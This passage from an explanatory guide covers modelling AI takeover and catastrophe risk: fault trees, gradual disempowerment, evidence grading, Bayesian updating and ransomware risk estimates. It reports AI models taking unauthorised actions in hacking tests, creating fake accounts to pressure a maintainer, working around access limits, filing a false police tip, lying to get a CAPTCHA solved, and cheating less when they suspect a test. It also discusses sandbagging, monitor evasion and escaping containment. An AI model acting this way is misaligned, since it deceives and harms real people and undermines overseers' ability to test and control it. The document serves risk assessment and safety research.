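Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so the objection must concern the inputs. For ASI-PATH, the complaint about missing routes is fairly weak if P is read only as the probability of a catastrophe caused by a self-improving ASI. The six conditions come close to defining such a catastrophe, and the catch-alls cover unusual versions of it. P leaves out other AI catastrophes, so it is a lower bound on the total risk from AI. The complaint about failing to update is more serious, because a very capable AI would be harder to contain and its goals would be harder to check. One remedy is to add the AI's capability to the model as a variable that affects both P3 and P4, as hacking skill did for the two safeguards in the sandbox example.

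### Sudden and gradual takeovers

ASI-PATH covers an overnight takeover by one machine, but also a "soft" takeoff slow enough for people to intervene, and it allows for more than one ASI. Every path involves self-improvement and a decisive advantage over humanity. The model leaves out people gradually handing over control to many AIs, none of which ever seizes power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy and the state. Companies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge lose out to those that don't. People then earn less and, as consumers, have less influence over what the economy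 produces. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can also use their new wealth to shape laws and public opinion, making them wealthier still. In the milder version, people remain rich but can no longer direct the economy. In the worse version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

This can happen even if every AI does what its designers want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that solving goal safety would not solve the problem. A government that relied on ASI-PATH alone would conclude that it would, because success at P4 is enough to prevent a catastrophe in ASI-PATH.

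Their case rests mainly on incentives, since the long-run data don't yet show a change. By their own account, the share of income going to American workers has been stable for over a century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. A modeller should make that assumption an explicit condition, because a financial crash, a war or a public backlash could interrupt the process.

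*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes sudden, "decisive" catastrophes from gradual, "accumulative" ones, and concedes that accumulative risks are harder to model mathematically. That difficulty is a practical reason why models focus on sudden takeovers, but it isn't evidence that sudden takeovers are more likely.

The minister's specification covers only deaths caused by a self-improving ASI, so most gradual scenarios fall outside it. If she cares about them, her analysts should build a second model with its own outcome, such as people losing the ability to direct their economy and government. Adding that outcome to ASI-PATH with an OR gate would combine two very different harms into one number.

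### Searching for missing paths

Fault trees are good at organising paths that someone has already thought of. To find others, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes *aspect-oriented hazard analysis*, which starts from the AI itself. Assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do), and of the areas of life it could affect. They look for hazards in each and in nearby combinations, then trace the causal chains forward from the system and backward from the harm.

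Suppose the minister permits the developer's AI to train its successors. The AI can write training code, knows how training shapes a model's goals, and has access to their training data. None of these is alarming alone, but together they suggest that the AI could pass on unsafe goals without leaving its sandbox. ASI-PATH covers this path under "adversary failure", which includes interference by another AI. But someone reading the tree from the top would see only that label and might never think of the path.

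Wisakanto and colleagues also divide hazards by where they arise: inside the AI, between AIs, between the AI and its immediate surroundings, or as effects spread through society. ASI-PATH covers goals and containment in detail but includes almost nothing on the last category, which is where the gradual scenarios belong.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers a different checklist. He describes each risk along seven dimensions:

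- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether the AI causes it by succeeding at something or by failing
- whether humans, AIs or both are responsible
- whether one agent or several are involved
- whether the causal path is linear
- whether the harm spreads to outsiders
- whether it is a direct effect or a reaction to one

He then draws a flowchart that leads from a hazard (such as a model that can explain how to make biological weapons) to an event (such as the release of a pathogen) and then to the consequences.

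Analysts can find gaps by taking an existing path and changing its answer on one dimension. The standard scenario in ASI-PATH is unintended harm caused directly by a highly competent AI. If the harm is intended instead, the path could involve a developer who wants the ASI to dominate the world, which Barrett and Baum mention as one reason a project might have no containment. If the harm is indirect, the path could be a war between states that fear losing the race to superintelligence, which could kill hundreds of millions of people before any ASI exists. ASI-PATH doesn't include this path and the minister's specification excludes it, but she would probably want to know about it.

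No search can prove that a map is complete, but analysts can roughly estimate how many paths are missing by asking two teams to search separately. If one team finds 20 paths, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, then the second team found half of the first team's paths. If its 15 paths are also about half of all the paths, there are roughly 30, of which the teams have found 25. This is probably an underestimate, because teams that have read the same books will miss the same things.

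### Why feedback loops do not fit

A fault tree runs in one direction, from causes at the bottom to the outcome at the top, so it can't show an event contributing to its own causes. This happens in the gradual scenario, where wealth brings political influence, which brings more wealth.

Standard Bayesian networks also exclude loops, because the probabilities an analyst assigns around a loop can contradict each other. Suppose she has two yes-or-no variables, whether AI companies have great political influence and whether regulation is lax, and draws an arrow each way. She needs four probabilities: those of influence when regulation is lax and when it is strict, and those of lax regulation with and without influence. But the two variables have only four combinations, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so three numbers determine everything, and four chosen separately will usually be inconsistent.

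The usual way to remove a feedback loop is to give each variable a date. Influence in 2027 affects regulation in 2028, which affects influence in 2029, so the arrows only run forwards in time. This makes the model larger, since ten variables with a copy for every year from 2027 to 2050 become 240. Analysts may prefer to simulate the loop separately and enter the result in the tree as the probability of a single event.

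Modellers can't ignore a feedback loop, because small differences in its strength have large effects. Suppose people have lost 1% of their influence over the economy, and the lost share grows by a tenth each year. After 25 years they will have lost 11%. If it grows by a fifth instead, they will have lost 95%. A diagram with a single box labelled "people lose influence" leaves out the growth rate, which matters most.

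Loops also affect sudden takeovers. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that traditional methods combine the failure rates of known parts, whereas an AI may fail in ways nobody anticipated, and may change as its developers retrain it or as it modifies itself. A sandbox with a constant 1% chance of failing each day has only a 3% chance of lasting a year. The daily risk rises if the AI learns from each attempt, and falls if the developer notices the attempts and repairs the weaknesses. P3 therefore depends on how long containment has to last and on whether the AI or the developer learns faster. For risks with non-linear paths, Chin recommends methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions between parts that may each be working as intended.

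### When to stop adding detail

Splitting a condition into parts is useful when the parts rest on different evidence, or when a precaution would affect one part more than another. Otherwise it mainly creates more numbers to guess. One of the 30 nodes in ASI-PATH's goal-safety branch, for example, is that an attempt based on mathematical proof fails before takeoff because of a mistake in the theory, and few experts could say how likely that is.

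Long chains are also hard to think about. Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work had around 30 probabilities, and was one of those Yudkowsky criticized. A commenter noted that if the early steps went well, the likely explanation would be that cryonics had become popular and successful, which would improve the odds of almost every later step. The commenter called adjusting 30 numbers for all such possibilities "daunting". Carlsmith points out that short chains have a problem too, because merging steps can hide how many separate things have to happen.

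Analysts can check the level of detail by asking the same person for both a short and a long version. Soares's 77% and 69% are close enough that choosing between three and six premises would rarely change a decision. If the short version had given 40% and the long one 4%, the analysts would need to find out which steps caused the gap before showing either figure to a minister.

The minister's analysts should use her three options to decide where to add detail to her model. ASI-PATH doesn't split P2 into seed AIs built at home and abroad, but they should, because her decision directly controls only those built at home. They should also split P3 into AIs that nobody tries to contain and AIs that escape, since requiring a tested containment system would reduce the two by different amounts. They can leave whole brain emulation in the catch-all unless a project to build one appears. P5 and P6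 can stay as single numbers, because none of her options would change them much.

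## Collecting and grading the evidence

Every number in the minister's model needs evidence, but nobody has built a superintelligence to study. Her analysts therefore have to reason from experiments on existing AI, incidents, history and theory. They will also ask experts, but Jackson and colleagues point out that experts struggle to give informed judgements without this kind of data.

### What each kind of evidence can show

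Experiments and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are the easiest evidence to check, since other researchers can repeat them and change one condition at a time. They show what an AI can do, but not how often it would do so outside the test. Analysts can infer more about a future ASI from an AI's successes than from its failures. If an AI can break out of a particular sandbox today, a far more capable one presumably could too, but if it fails, its successor may succeed next year. This doesn't hold for tests of an AI's inclinations, because developers can train a bad inclination away and a later model can pick up a new one.

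Incidents often involve real people and computer systems, which few experiments do. But nobody controls the conditions, and companies largely decide which incidents the public hears about. Records also tend to lack detail about the AI's role. For example, participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop noted that software vulnerability databases don't usually record what an AI contributed.

Historical analogies provide frequencies, such as how often a newly arrived species drove others to extinction. These frequencies are relevant only if the causes of the earlier outcomes would also operate with an ASI.

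Theorists can reason about an ASI directly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Turner and colleagues about agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. It shows that for most rewards, an agent's best strategy is to seek power by keeping many options open. But the proof describes agents that follow the best possible strategy, and only experiments can show whether training produces anything similar.

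### Baum's comparison in 2024

Seth Baum, who built ASI-PATH with Barrett, later compared real AI systems with what a takeover might require. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, which appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025, lists seven characteristics drawn mainly from Bostrom's work:

- C1, intelligence amplification: the AI can increase its own abilities
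- C2, strategising: it can plan for distant goals against intelligent opponents
- C3, social manipulation: it can get people to help it, knowingly or not
- C4, hacking: it can find and exploit security flaws
- C5, technology research: it can invent technology that gives it power over people
- C6, economic productivity: it can earn money or make human workers unnecessary
- C7, dangerous goals: it pursues goals that would lead to a takeover catastrophe

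The risk is then

R = PT(C1…C6) × PK(C7)

where PT is the probability that AI is able to take over and PK is the probability that a catastrophe follows if it is able to. The formula is only partial, because Baum doesn't specify how the six capabilities combine to give PT. Multiplying six scores together would be wrong. An AI that is good at manipulating people can trick an employee into revealing a password, so it needs less skill at hacking. Baum also warns that the characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover.

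PK applies only to AIs that could take over, so finding harmless goals in a weaker AI is little evidence about it. Baum considers, for example, the argument that language models only match patterns in text and so would never try to seize resources. A model that understands the world so poorly probably couldn't take over anyway, and one that understands it better might have dangerous goals.

Baum found that the models of 2024 fell well short of the capabilities a takeover might need. GPT-4 struggled to write a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order, which its testers attributed to poor planning. Hackers and scientists used language models as tools, but the models didn't run operations or research programmes themselves. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because it kept producing false science. The models did better at manipulation. One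 reportedly told a worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, for it.

Baum judged PT to be low for those models, perhaps very low, but not zero. Tests might have missed some capabilities, a takeover might require less than theorists think, and an AI might hide what it can do. He advised governments to watch for changes in the seven characteristics and to act more aggressively if warning signs appeared.

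### The same comparison in late 2026

Baum's finding describes conditions in 2024, which have since changed. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. Baum had written that takeover would be a much bigger concern if existing language models did most of the cutting-edge work on new ones. Anthropic's estimate falls short of that, but the share in February was less than 1%.

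An incident during testing provides evidence on planning, manipulation and hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that AI models had taken unauthorised actions during its hacking tests. One of them was Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

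In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

Two other sources are relevant to the comparison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. By the end of 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on research on more than 30 leading AI systems, had already found that these systems were becoming competitive with human experts.

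| Characteristic | Baum's finding in 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 Intelligence amplification | Worked in narrow areas, such as coding problems | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August | People supervise the work |
| C2 Strategising | Poor, even in word puzzles | Mythos 5 attempted an attack with several stages | Long campaigns against alert opponents |
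| C3 Social manipulation | Some deception, mostly in games | Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real person | Manipulating whole institutions |
| C4 Hacking | A tool for human hackers | Claude models entered real systems without permission | Keeping control once defenders respond |
| C5 Technology research | A tool for human scientists | AI leads some AI research and rivals experts in other fields | Inventing ways to overpower people |
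| C6 Economic productivity | Helped workers, but lost money for developers | AI does a growing share of an AI company's research | An economy that doesn't need people |
| C7 Dangerous goals | Unclear | Mythos 5 attacked despite expecting harm to real people | Pursuing power beyond the assigned task |

"Well short" no longer describes hacking or planning. Several entries are the kind of warning sign Baum wanted governments to watch for. The evidence on C6 is thin. It comes from a single company, and Kulveit and colleagues found no long-run fall in American workers' share of income in the data available in 2025.

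C7 is the hardest to judge. Anthropic observes that in the four cases of unauthorised access, Claude pursued no goal other than solving the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what it had done. This is better evidence of an AI that disregards limits to finish a task than of one that wants power for itself. It is only partly reassuring, since Baum's takeover scenarios include an AI that destroys humanity as a by-product of pursuing an ordinary goal.

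### Scoring studies for validity

The table puts a company's estimate, a handful of incidents and years of government testing side by side, as if they were equally good. Uuk and colleagues propose a way to grade such evidence. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate, and asked three questions about each study:

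- Construct validity: does the study measure the property it claims to measure? An AI that correctly answers questions about itself may only have memorised the answers.
- Content validity: does it cover the whole property? A test of persuasion in one kind of debate leaves out most of what persuasion involves.
- External validity: would the result hold outside the experiment?

Three raters independently marked each study "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient" on each question and settled most differences by majority vote. A single "insufficient" makes a study's evidence about a property "speculative". Otherwise, at least two "reasonable" marks make the property "highly plausible", and fewer make it "weakly plausible". If the study found evidence against the property, the labels become "highly implausible" and "weakly implausible". Uuk and colleagues then combined the results for each property.

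Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Replication was rated speculative because its two studies had opposite results. Situational awareness, meaning an AI's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible. No study was rated "reasonable" for external validity. For example, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested whether 16 models would resist being shut down, but only in scenarios where harmful action was the model's only way to preserve its goal. Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as a whole as "weakly plausible".

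The label grades the strength of the evidence rather than giving a probability, though a minister could easily misread it as "unlikely". A blurred X-ray that might show a fracture is weak evidence of one, but a doctor wouldn't conclude from it that the bone is probably sound. Most of the studies found the property they were looking for, but received lower grades because their settings were artificial. They also covered only models available up to mid-2025. Better evidence may never be available for the most dangerous properties. For example, a fully realistic test of whether an AI can spread across the internet would require letting it try.

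The rubric could separate good studies from bad ones better. "Caution" made up 79% of individual marks and 24 of the 25 final scores for external validity, so an official learns that almost every study has flaws but not which to rely on. The verdicts also depend on how strict the raters are. Under stricter marking, strategic deception is the only property that remains weakly plausible, while under more generous marking both deception and agency (the ability to plan and act independently) become highly plausible. Some studies also count several times, with two supplying 6 of the 25 gradings, including both for self-preservation.

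### Grading an incident

The same three questions apply to incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description.

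External validity is good, because the websites were real. Construct validity is much weaker. An AI might submit a false police tip because it is willing to deceive people, or because its task seemed to involve filling in forms. Content validity is hard for outsiders to assess, since Anthropic withheld details to avoid exposing weaknesses in the sites. The report is therefore good evidence that Claude sometimes works around restrictions, but weak evidence about P4, the chance that attempts to give an ASI safe goals will fail.

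Analysts should grade an incident's severity separately from what it reveals about the AI. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier. That matters to whoever has to repair the damage, but even a harmless incident can reveal a dangerous tendency, and an expensive one may result only from a typing error. Incidents also help evaluators design experiments. Anthropic calls case studies of misbehaviour "concrete anchor points", because once evaluators have seen an AI alter a record or hide a code change, they can measure how often similar things happen.

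A list of incidents doesn't give a rate without a total to divide by, and even then the rate can mislead. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's test, or 21%. Anthropic found its four cases of unauthorised access in a search of about 481 million transcripts, or roughly one in 120 million. The rates differ so much mainly because every AISI run gave the model a hacking task and an internet connection, while most of the transcripts gave the model little chance to break into anything. Neither rate is the probability that Claude would misbehave in an office, and neither shows how well a good sandbox would contain a model, because the models already had internet access.

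The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It found the fourth only while collecting transcripts for METR, because the original search had missed a set of transcripts in which the AI could reach the internet. All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, which had described the exercise to Claude as an offline simulation but mistakenly left it connected to the internet. Because the cases share this origin, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones.

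### When the AI suspects a test

Newer evidence has weakened the validity review's verdict against situational awareness more than any of its other verdicts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal investigations found Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 to be the most situationally aware of its recent models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) raises the related concern, based on pre-release tests of models, that several of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI appear to be weakening.

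If an AI behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the suspicion is harmless, so analysts need to know whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse the awareness made the model behave.

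A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line to explain that the task was part of a benchmark of AI behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, so peralice calls it very tentative.

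Suppose an AI cheats 34% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 7% of the time when it does. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it will cheat on about 10% of them overall (0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34%), and its developer would underestimate cheating in ordinary use by a factor of more than three. A newer model that recognised every test would cheat on only 7% of them and look safer, even if it still cheated 34% of the time in ordinary use.

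XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. Lower scores alone can't settle the question, because either cause would produce them.

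An AI's suspicion that it is being tested weakens good results much more than bad ones, because the AI may be behaving well only to pass the test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the AI's reasoning mentions a simulation, and not to excuse it on the grounds that the AI thought no real person would suffer. Their own results support this advice, as does an Anthropic experiment in which Mythos 5 continued its attack after researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real.

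Models that recognise tests could also distort capability results by deliberately underperforming. Analysts should therefore give good test results a lower grade as models become more capable. An ASI would presumably be better than any existing model at recognising a test, so a clean record would be the weakest evidence for the system that worries the minister most. Analysts can at least measure how large the problem is by comparing behaviour with and without hints of a test, as peralice did.

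### Reference classes and analogies

A forecaster estimating whether a new restaurant will survive might start with the share of past new restaurants that did. Those past restaurants are a *reference class*, and the share that survived is a *base rate*. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tries this method for AI with superhuman general intelligence, using several reference classes to which its arrival might belong. The percentages below are weighted averages over several ways of measuring each class.

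| Reference class | What the base rate measures | Average | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More intelligent species | Share of other species driven extinct | 6.7% | Biological causes may not apply to AI |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% | The starting assumption largely decides it |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | Cars and medicines fail in different ways |
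| Existing AI systems | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0.07% | A shaky extrapolation from small incidents |
| Known extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | Asteroids don't have goals |

The highest average is over a thousand times the lowest. Critics call the resulting arguments "reference-class tennis", because each side can answer one class with another that suits it better. Estimates within a class also depend on judgement. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so a simple count gives zero. Freitas-Groff instead starts from a standard assumption that is roughly equivalent to having already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After *n* threatening inventions without an extinction, the estimated chance for the next is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1). Counting 7 such inventions gives about 6% and counting 80 gives 0.6%, which are close to the highest and lowest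 figures that Freitas-Groff reports for this class.

The estimated chance that such an AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes. Estimates of the share of humanity's resources the AI would end up controlling range from 5% to 60%.

A more basic objection is that superintelligence belongs to no reference class, since nothing like it has ever existed. Freitas-Groff concedes that it is unprecedented, but replies that it loosely fits several classes and that base rates should be only the starting point for a forecast. He also points out that the exercise shows what a pessimist or an optimist has to believe. The more closely someone thinks the arrival of AI resembles that of humans among other animals, the more worried they should be.

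The objection is a good reason not to use the average of the classes as the probability of catastrophe, but a weaker reason not to use one class for one step of a model. People who wanted meat or land drove many large animals to extinction without intending to. An ASI that was indifferent to humans might treat them similarly, so the species class is some evidence about how many people would die if all six of ASI-PATH's conditions held. It is not evidence about whether anyone will build a seed AI or whether containment will fail. Analysts who use an analogy should state the cause that the two cases share, so that critics can dispute it.

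Researchers can also test theory against history. Theorists argue that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to seek resources and protect itself. If so, people and animals should tend to do this too. Freitas-Groff notes that this makes an apparently abstract claim about AI partly checkable.

### A sample evidence log

An evidence log lists each claim with its source, the parameter it informs, a grade and any origins it shares with other entries. The grade applies only to that parameter, because the same incident can be good evidence about hacking but poor evidence about goals. Here is part of a log for the minister's model.

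| Claim | Source | Parameter | Grade | Shared origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026 | Anthropic's September estimate | P1, P2 | Medium: real work, but Anthropic's models did the rating | Same company as METR's study |
| AI research at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before | METR's October study | P1, P2 | Medium: outside assessors, uncertain pace | Relies on access to Anthropic |
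| Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs | Anthropic | P3, if nobody contains the AI | Medium: real targets, but safeguards off | Same incident as AISI's report |
| Claude models entered real systems in four cases | Anthropic | P3, if nobody contains the AI | Medium: real targets, but safeguards off | One partner built all four tests |
| Mythos 5 attacked despite expecting real harm | Järviniemi and colleagues | P4 | Medium: repeated, but in simulation | Follows up the 9 runs |
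| Claude worked around limits on real websites | Anthropic | P4 | Weak: motive unclear | Same developer as the rows above |
| Models deceived people in experiments | Uuk and colleagues | P4 | Weak: artificial settings, older models | Some studies count more than once |
| More intelligent species drove others extinct | Freitas-Groff | Deaths, if all six conditions hold | Weak: the causes may differ | None |

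The first six rows all concern Anthropic's models. This probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes and how much access it gives outsiders, more than any special danger from Claude, since Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models. The log has no entries for P5 or P6 because no experiment or incident so far bears on whether an ASI would make its own goals safe or give in to a threat. The analysts will have to base those two numbers on theory and expert opinion, and should label them that way.

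## Turning evidence into probabilities

Bayes' rule gives the minister's analysts a consistent way to decide how far each piece of evidence should move their estimates of P3 and P4. They need one because grades such as "medium" and "weak" don't specify a probability.

### Updating on a finding

The rule is easiest to apply to odds. If a claim has a probability of 20%, its odds are 1 to 4, meaning one chance that it is true for every four that it is false. To update on a finding, analysts multiply the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the finding if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

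Suppose assessors think there is a 20% chance that an AI is inclined to evade monitoring, and then the AI deletes a log file during a test. They estimate that an AI with this inclination would delete the file 60% of the time, and one without it 20% of the time, perhaps by mistaking the log for clutter. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. (These numbers are invented.)

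Suppose the AI deletes the log in five tests. If the tests are independent, the analysts multiply the odds by 3 five times. The odds become 243 to 4, a probability of 98%. But if all five tests used the same set-up, and the log had a misleading name, an AI that deleted it once would probably do so every time, whatever its inclinations. The four repeats would then have likelihood ratios close to 1. If each ratio is 1.05, the probability is 48%, slightly higher than after the first test.

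Treating related findings as independent double counts the evidence and can turn a suspicion into near-certainty. To avoid this, analysts should estimate how much more likely each new finding is if the claim is true than if it is false, *given the findings they have already counted*. Anthropic's four cases of unauthorised access share an origin, so the first should move the estimate much more than the other three. Analysts can also double count through the starting figure. If the 20% came from an expert who already knew about the deleted log, they shouldn't raise it again because of the log.

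Bayes' rule also shows why a clean test record is weak evidence of safety for an AI that can recognise tests. Suppose an AI with unsafe goals would pass a test 90% of the time, because it usually recognises the test, and a safe one would pass 99% of the time. If the initial probability of unsafe goals is 20%, a pass lowers it only to 18.5%. A failure raises it to 71%, because the unsafe AI is ten times as likely to fail.

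The likelihood ratios are mostly judgements, but they should be consistent with the grades in the evidence log. An analyst who has graded a study "weak" for P4 shouldn't give it a ratio of 10.

### Six steps from a benchmark to a dollar figure

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic way to get from test results to risk. The steps are to define scenarios, divide each into factors, estimate a baseline without AI, choose indicators, map the indicators to the factors and combine the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware against small firms, in which criminals copy a firm's data, encrypt the originals and demand payment.

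Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives hundreds of scenarios, most of them rare or implausible. In the ransomware scenario, a gang of about ten people with $1 million in resources attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public website.

**Factors.** Yearly damage is the number of gangs, times the number of attacks each attempts, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the damage when one does. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting in, spreading through the network and encrypting the data. Murray and colleagues include a step only if failing at it would end the attack, and they try not to count the same weakness twice. For example, poor backups could make both spreading and encryption easier, so they count poor backups mainly under spreading.

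**Baseline.** They use industry surveys, police cases and expert review to estimate the risk if attackers get no useful help from AI. The result is 10 gangs × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. As a check, they calculate that this implies each gang collects about $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which they consider plausible. In a small test of the review process, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three.

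**Key risk indicators** are measurements of an AI that analysts can use to estimate a factor. Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 cyber benchmarks and chose Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They wanted benchmarks that the best models hadn't yet mastered, that other researchers trusted, and whose tasks they could rank by difficulty.

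For each risk factor, experts consider a benchmark task and estimate what the factor would be if attackers had an AI that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. Repeating this for five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve relating benchmark score to the factor's value. Human experts did this for the ransomware scenario, and language models playing the part of experts did it for all nine scenarios.

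**Aggregation.** A Bayesian network combines the factors, and a computer draws many random values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of totals.

The table gives the most likely values for some of the factors. Those with AI come from the simulated experts.

| | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that masters both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
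| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Chance of encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $700,000 | $760,000 |
| Total damage per year | $102m | $103m | $196m |

The first two totals were calculated differently, so their closeness doesn't mean that AI made no difference. The $102 million is the product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution in which the middle 90% of results run from $9 million to $1.7 billion. When Murray and colleagues compared averages instead, the risk was higher with AI, and the human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did. The middle column is also more than a year out of date.

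Mapping benchmark results to probabilities is the weakest step. No benchmark measured how well an AI negotiates a ransom, so Murray and colleagues used Cybench, reasoning that performance on its cryptography puzzles gives some indication of how well a gang could encrypt the data. They also hold defences constant, although firms would presumably respond to a wave of attacks. The number of gangs is independent of the success rate in their model, but a higher success rate would attract more criminals. They advise against using the figures directly for decisions without further validation. For now, the method is more useful for identifying which assumption to challenge than for guiding decisions.

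### What carries over to superintelligence

The minister's analysts have already done the equivalent of the first two steps by writing her specification and adapting ASI-PATH's six conditions. Aggregation carries over too, but the minister needs the probability that a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity happens at least once by 2050, rather than an annual average. An annual average is meaningful for ransomware because the damage adds up over 128 successful attacks a year.

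The baseline step fails for artificial superintelligence because the baseline is zero: without AI, there can be no catastrophe caused by one. An expert who thinks AI will double the number of ransomware gangs can start from 10 and answer 20, but doubling zero gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense, though they still expect their method to apply to it. They meet a similar problem within cybersecurity, with amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. If nobody attempts this now, experts have no existing rate to adjust and must estimate one from scratch.

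Analysts can partly replace the missing baseline with baselines for individual conditions, where these exist. For P3, the rate at which skilled human hackers break out of similar sandboxes would be a reasonable starting point. Analysts can also use one of the minister's options as the reference, for example by estimating the risk if she forbids the project for a year and then estimating how much each alternative would change it. This is enough to compare the options, but the reference figure will still depend heavily on judgement.

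Indicators and mapping carry over only partly to ASI. The share of a company's AI research done by AI is a sensible indicator for P1 and P2, and tests of hacking and behaviour are relevant to P3 and P4, but P5 and P6 have no indicators. The experts who do the mapping also have less experience to draw on. A cybersecurity expert has seen many ransomware attacks and only has to imagine the effect of a better tool, but nobody has seen an attempt to contain an ASI, successful or not.

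### A score for loss of control

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, published in November 2026, offers a possible indicator for P4. Its researchers gave 13 AI models 29 kinds of test and scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores for riskier results. To measure self-preservation, for instance, they recorded how often a model abandoned a mission that endangered its survival. To measure sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, they compared a model's accuracy when it believed it was being evaluated with its accuracy when it believed it was in ordinary use.

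They averaged the results into scores for misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and monitoring evasion (E), and multiplied them:

loss-of-control score = M × C × E

They multiply the scores for motives, abilities and evading the monitor because they think a loss of control requires all three. A model that has bad motives and strong abilities but can't evade its monitor should remain controllable, so its score is low. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

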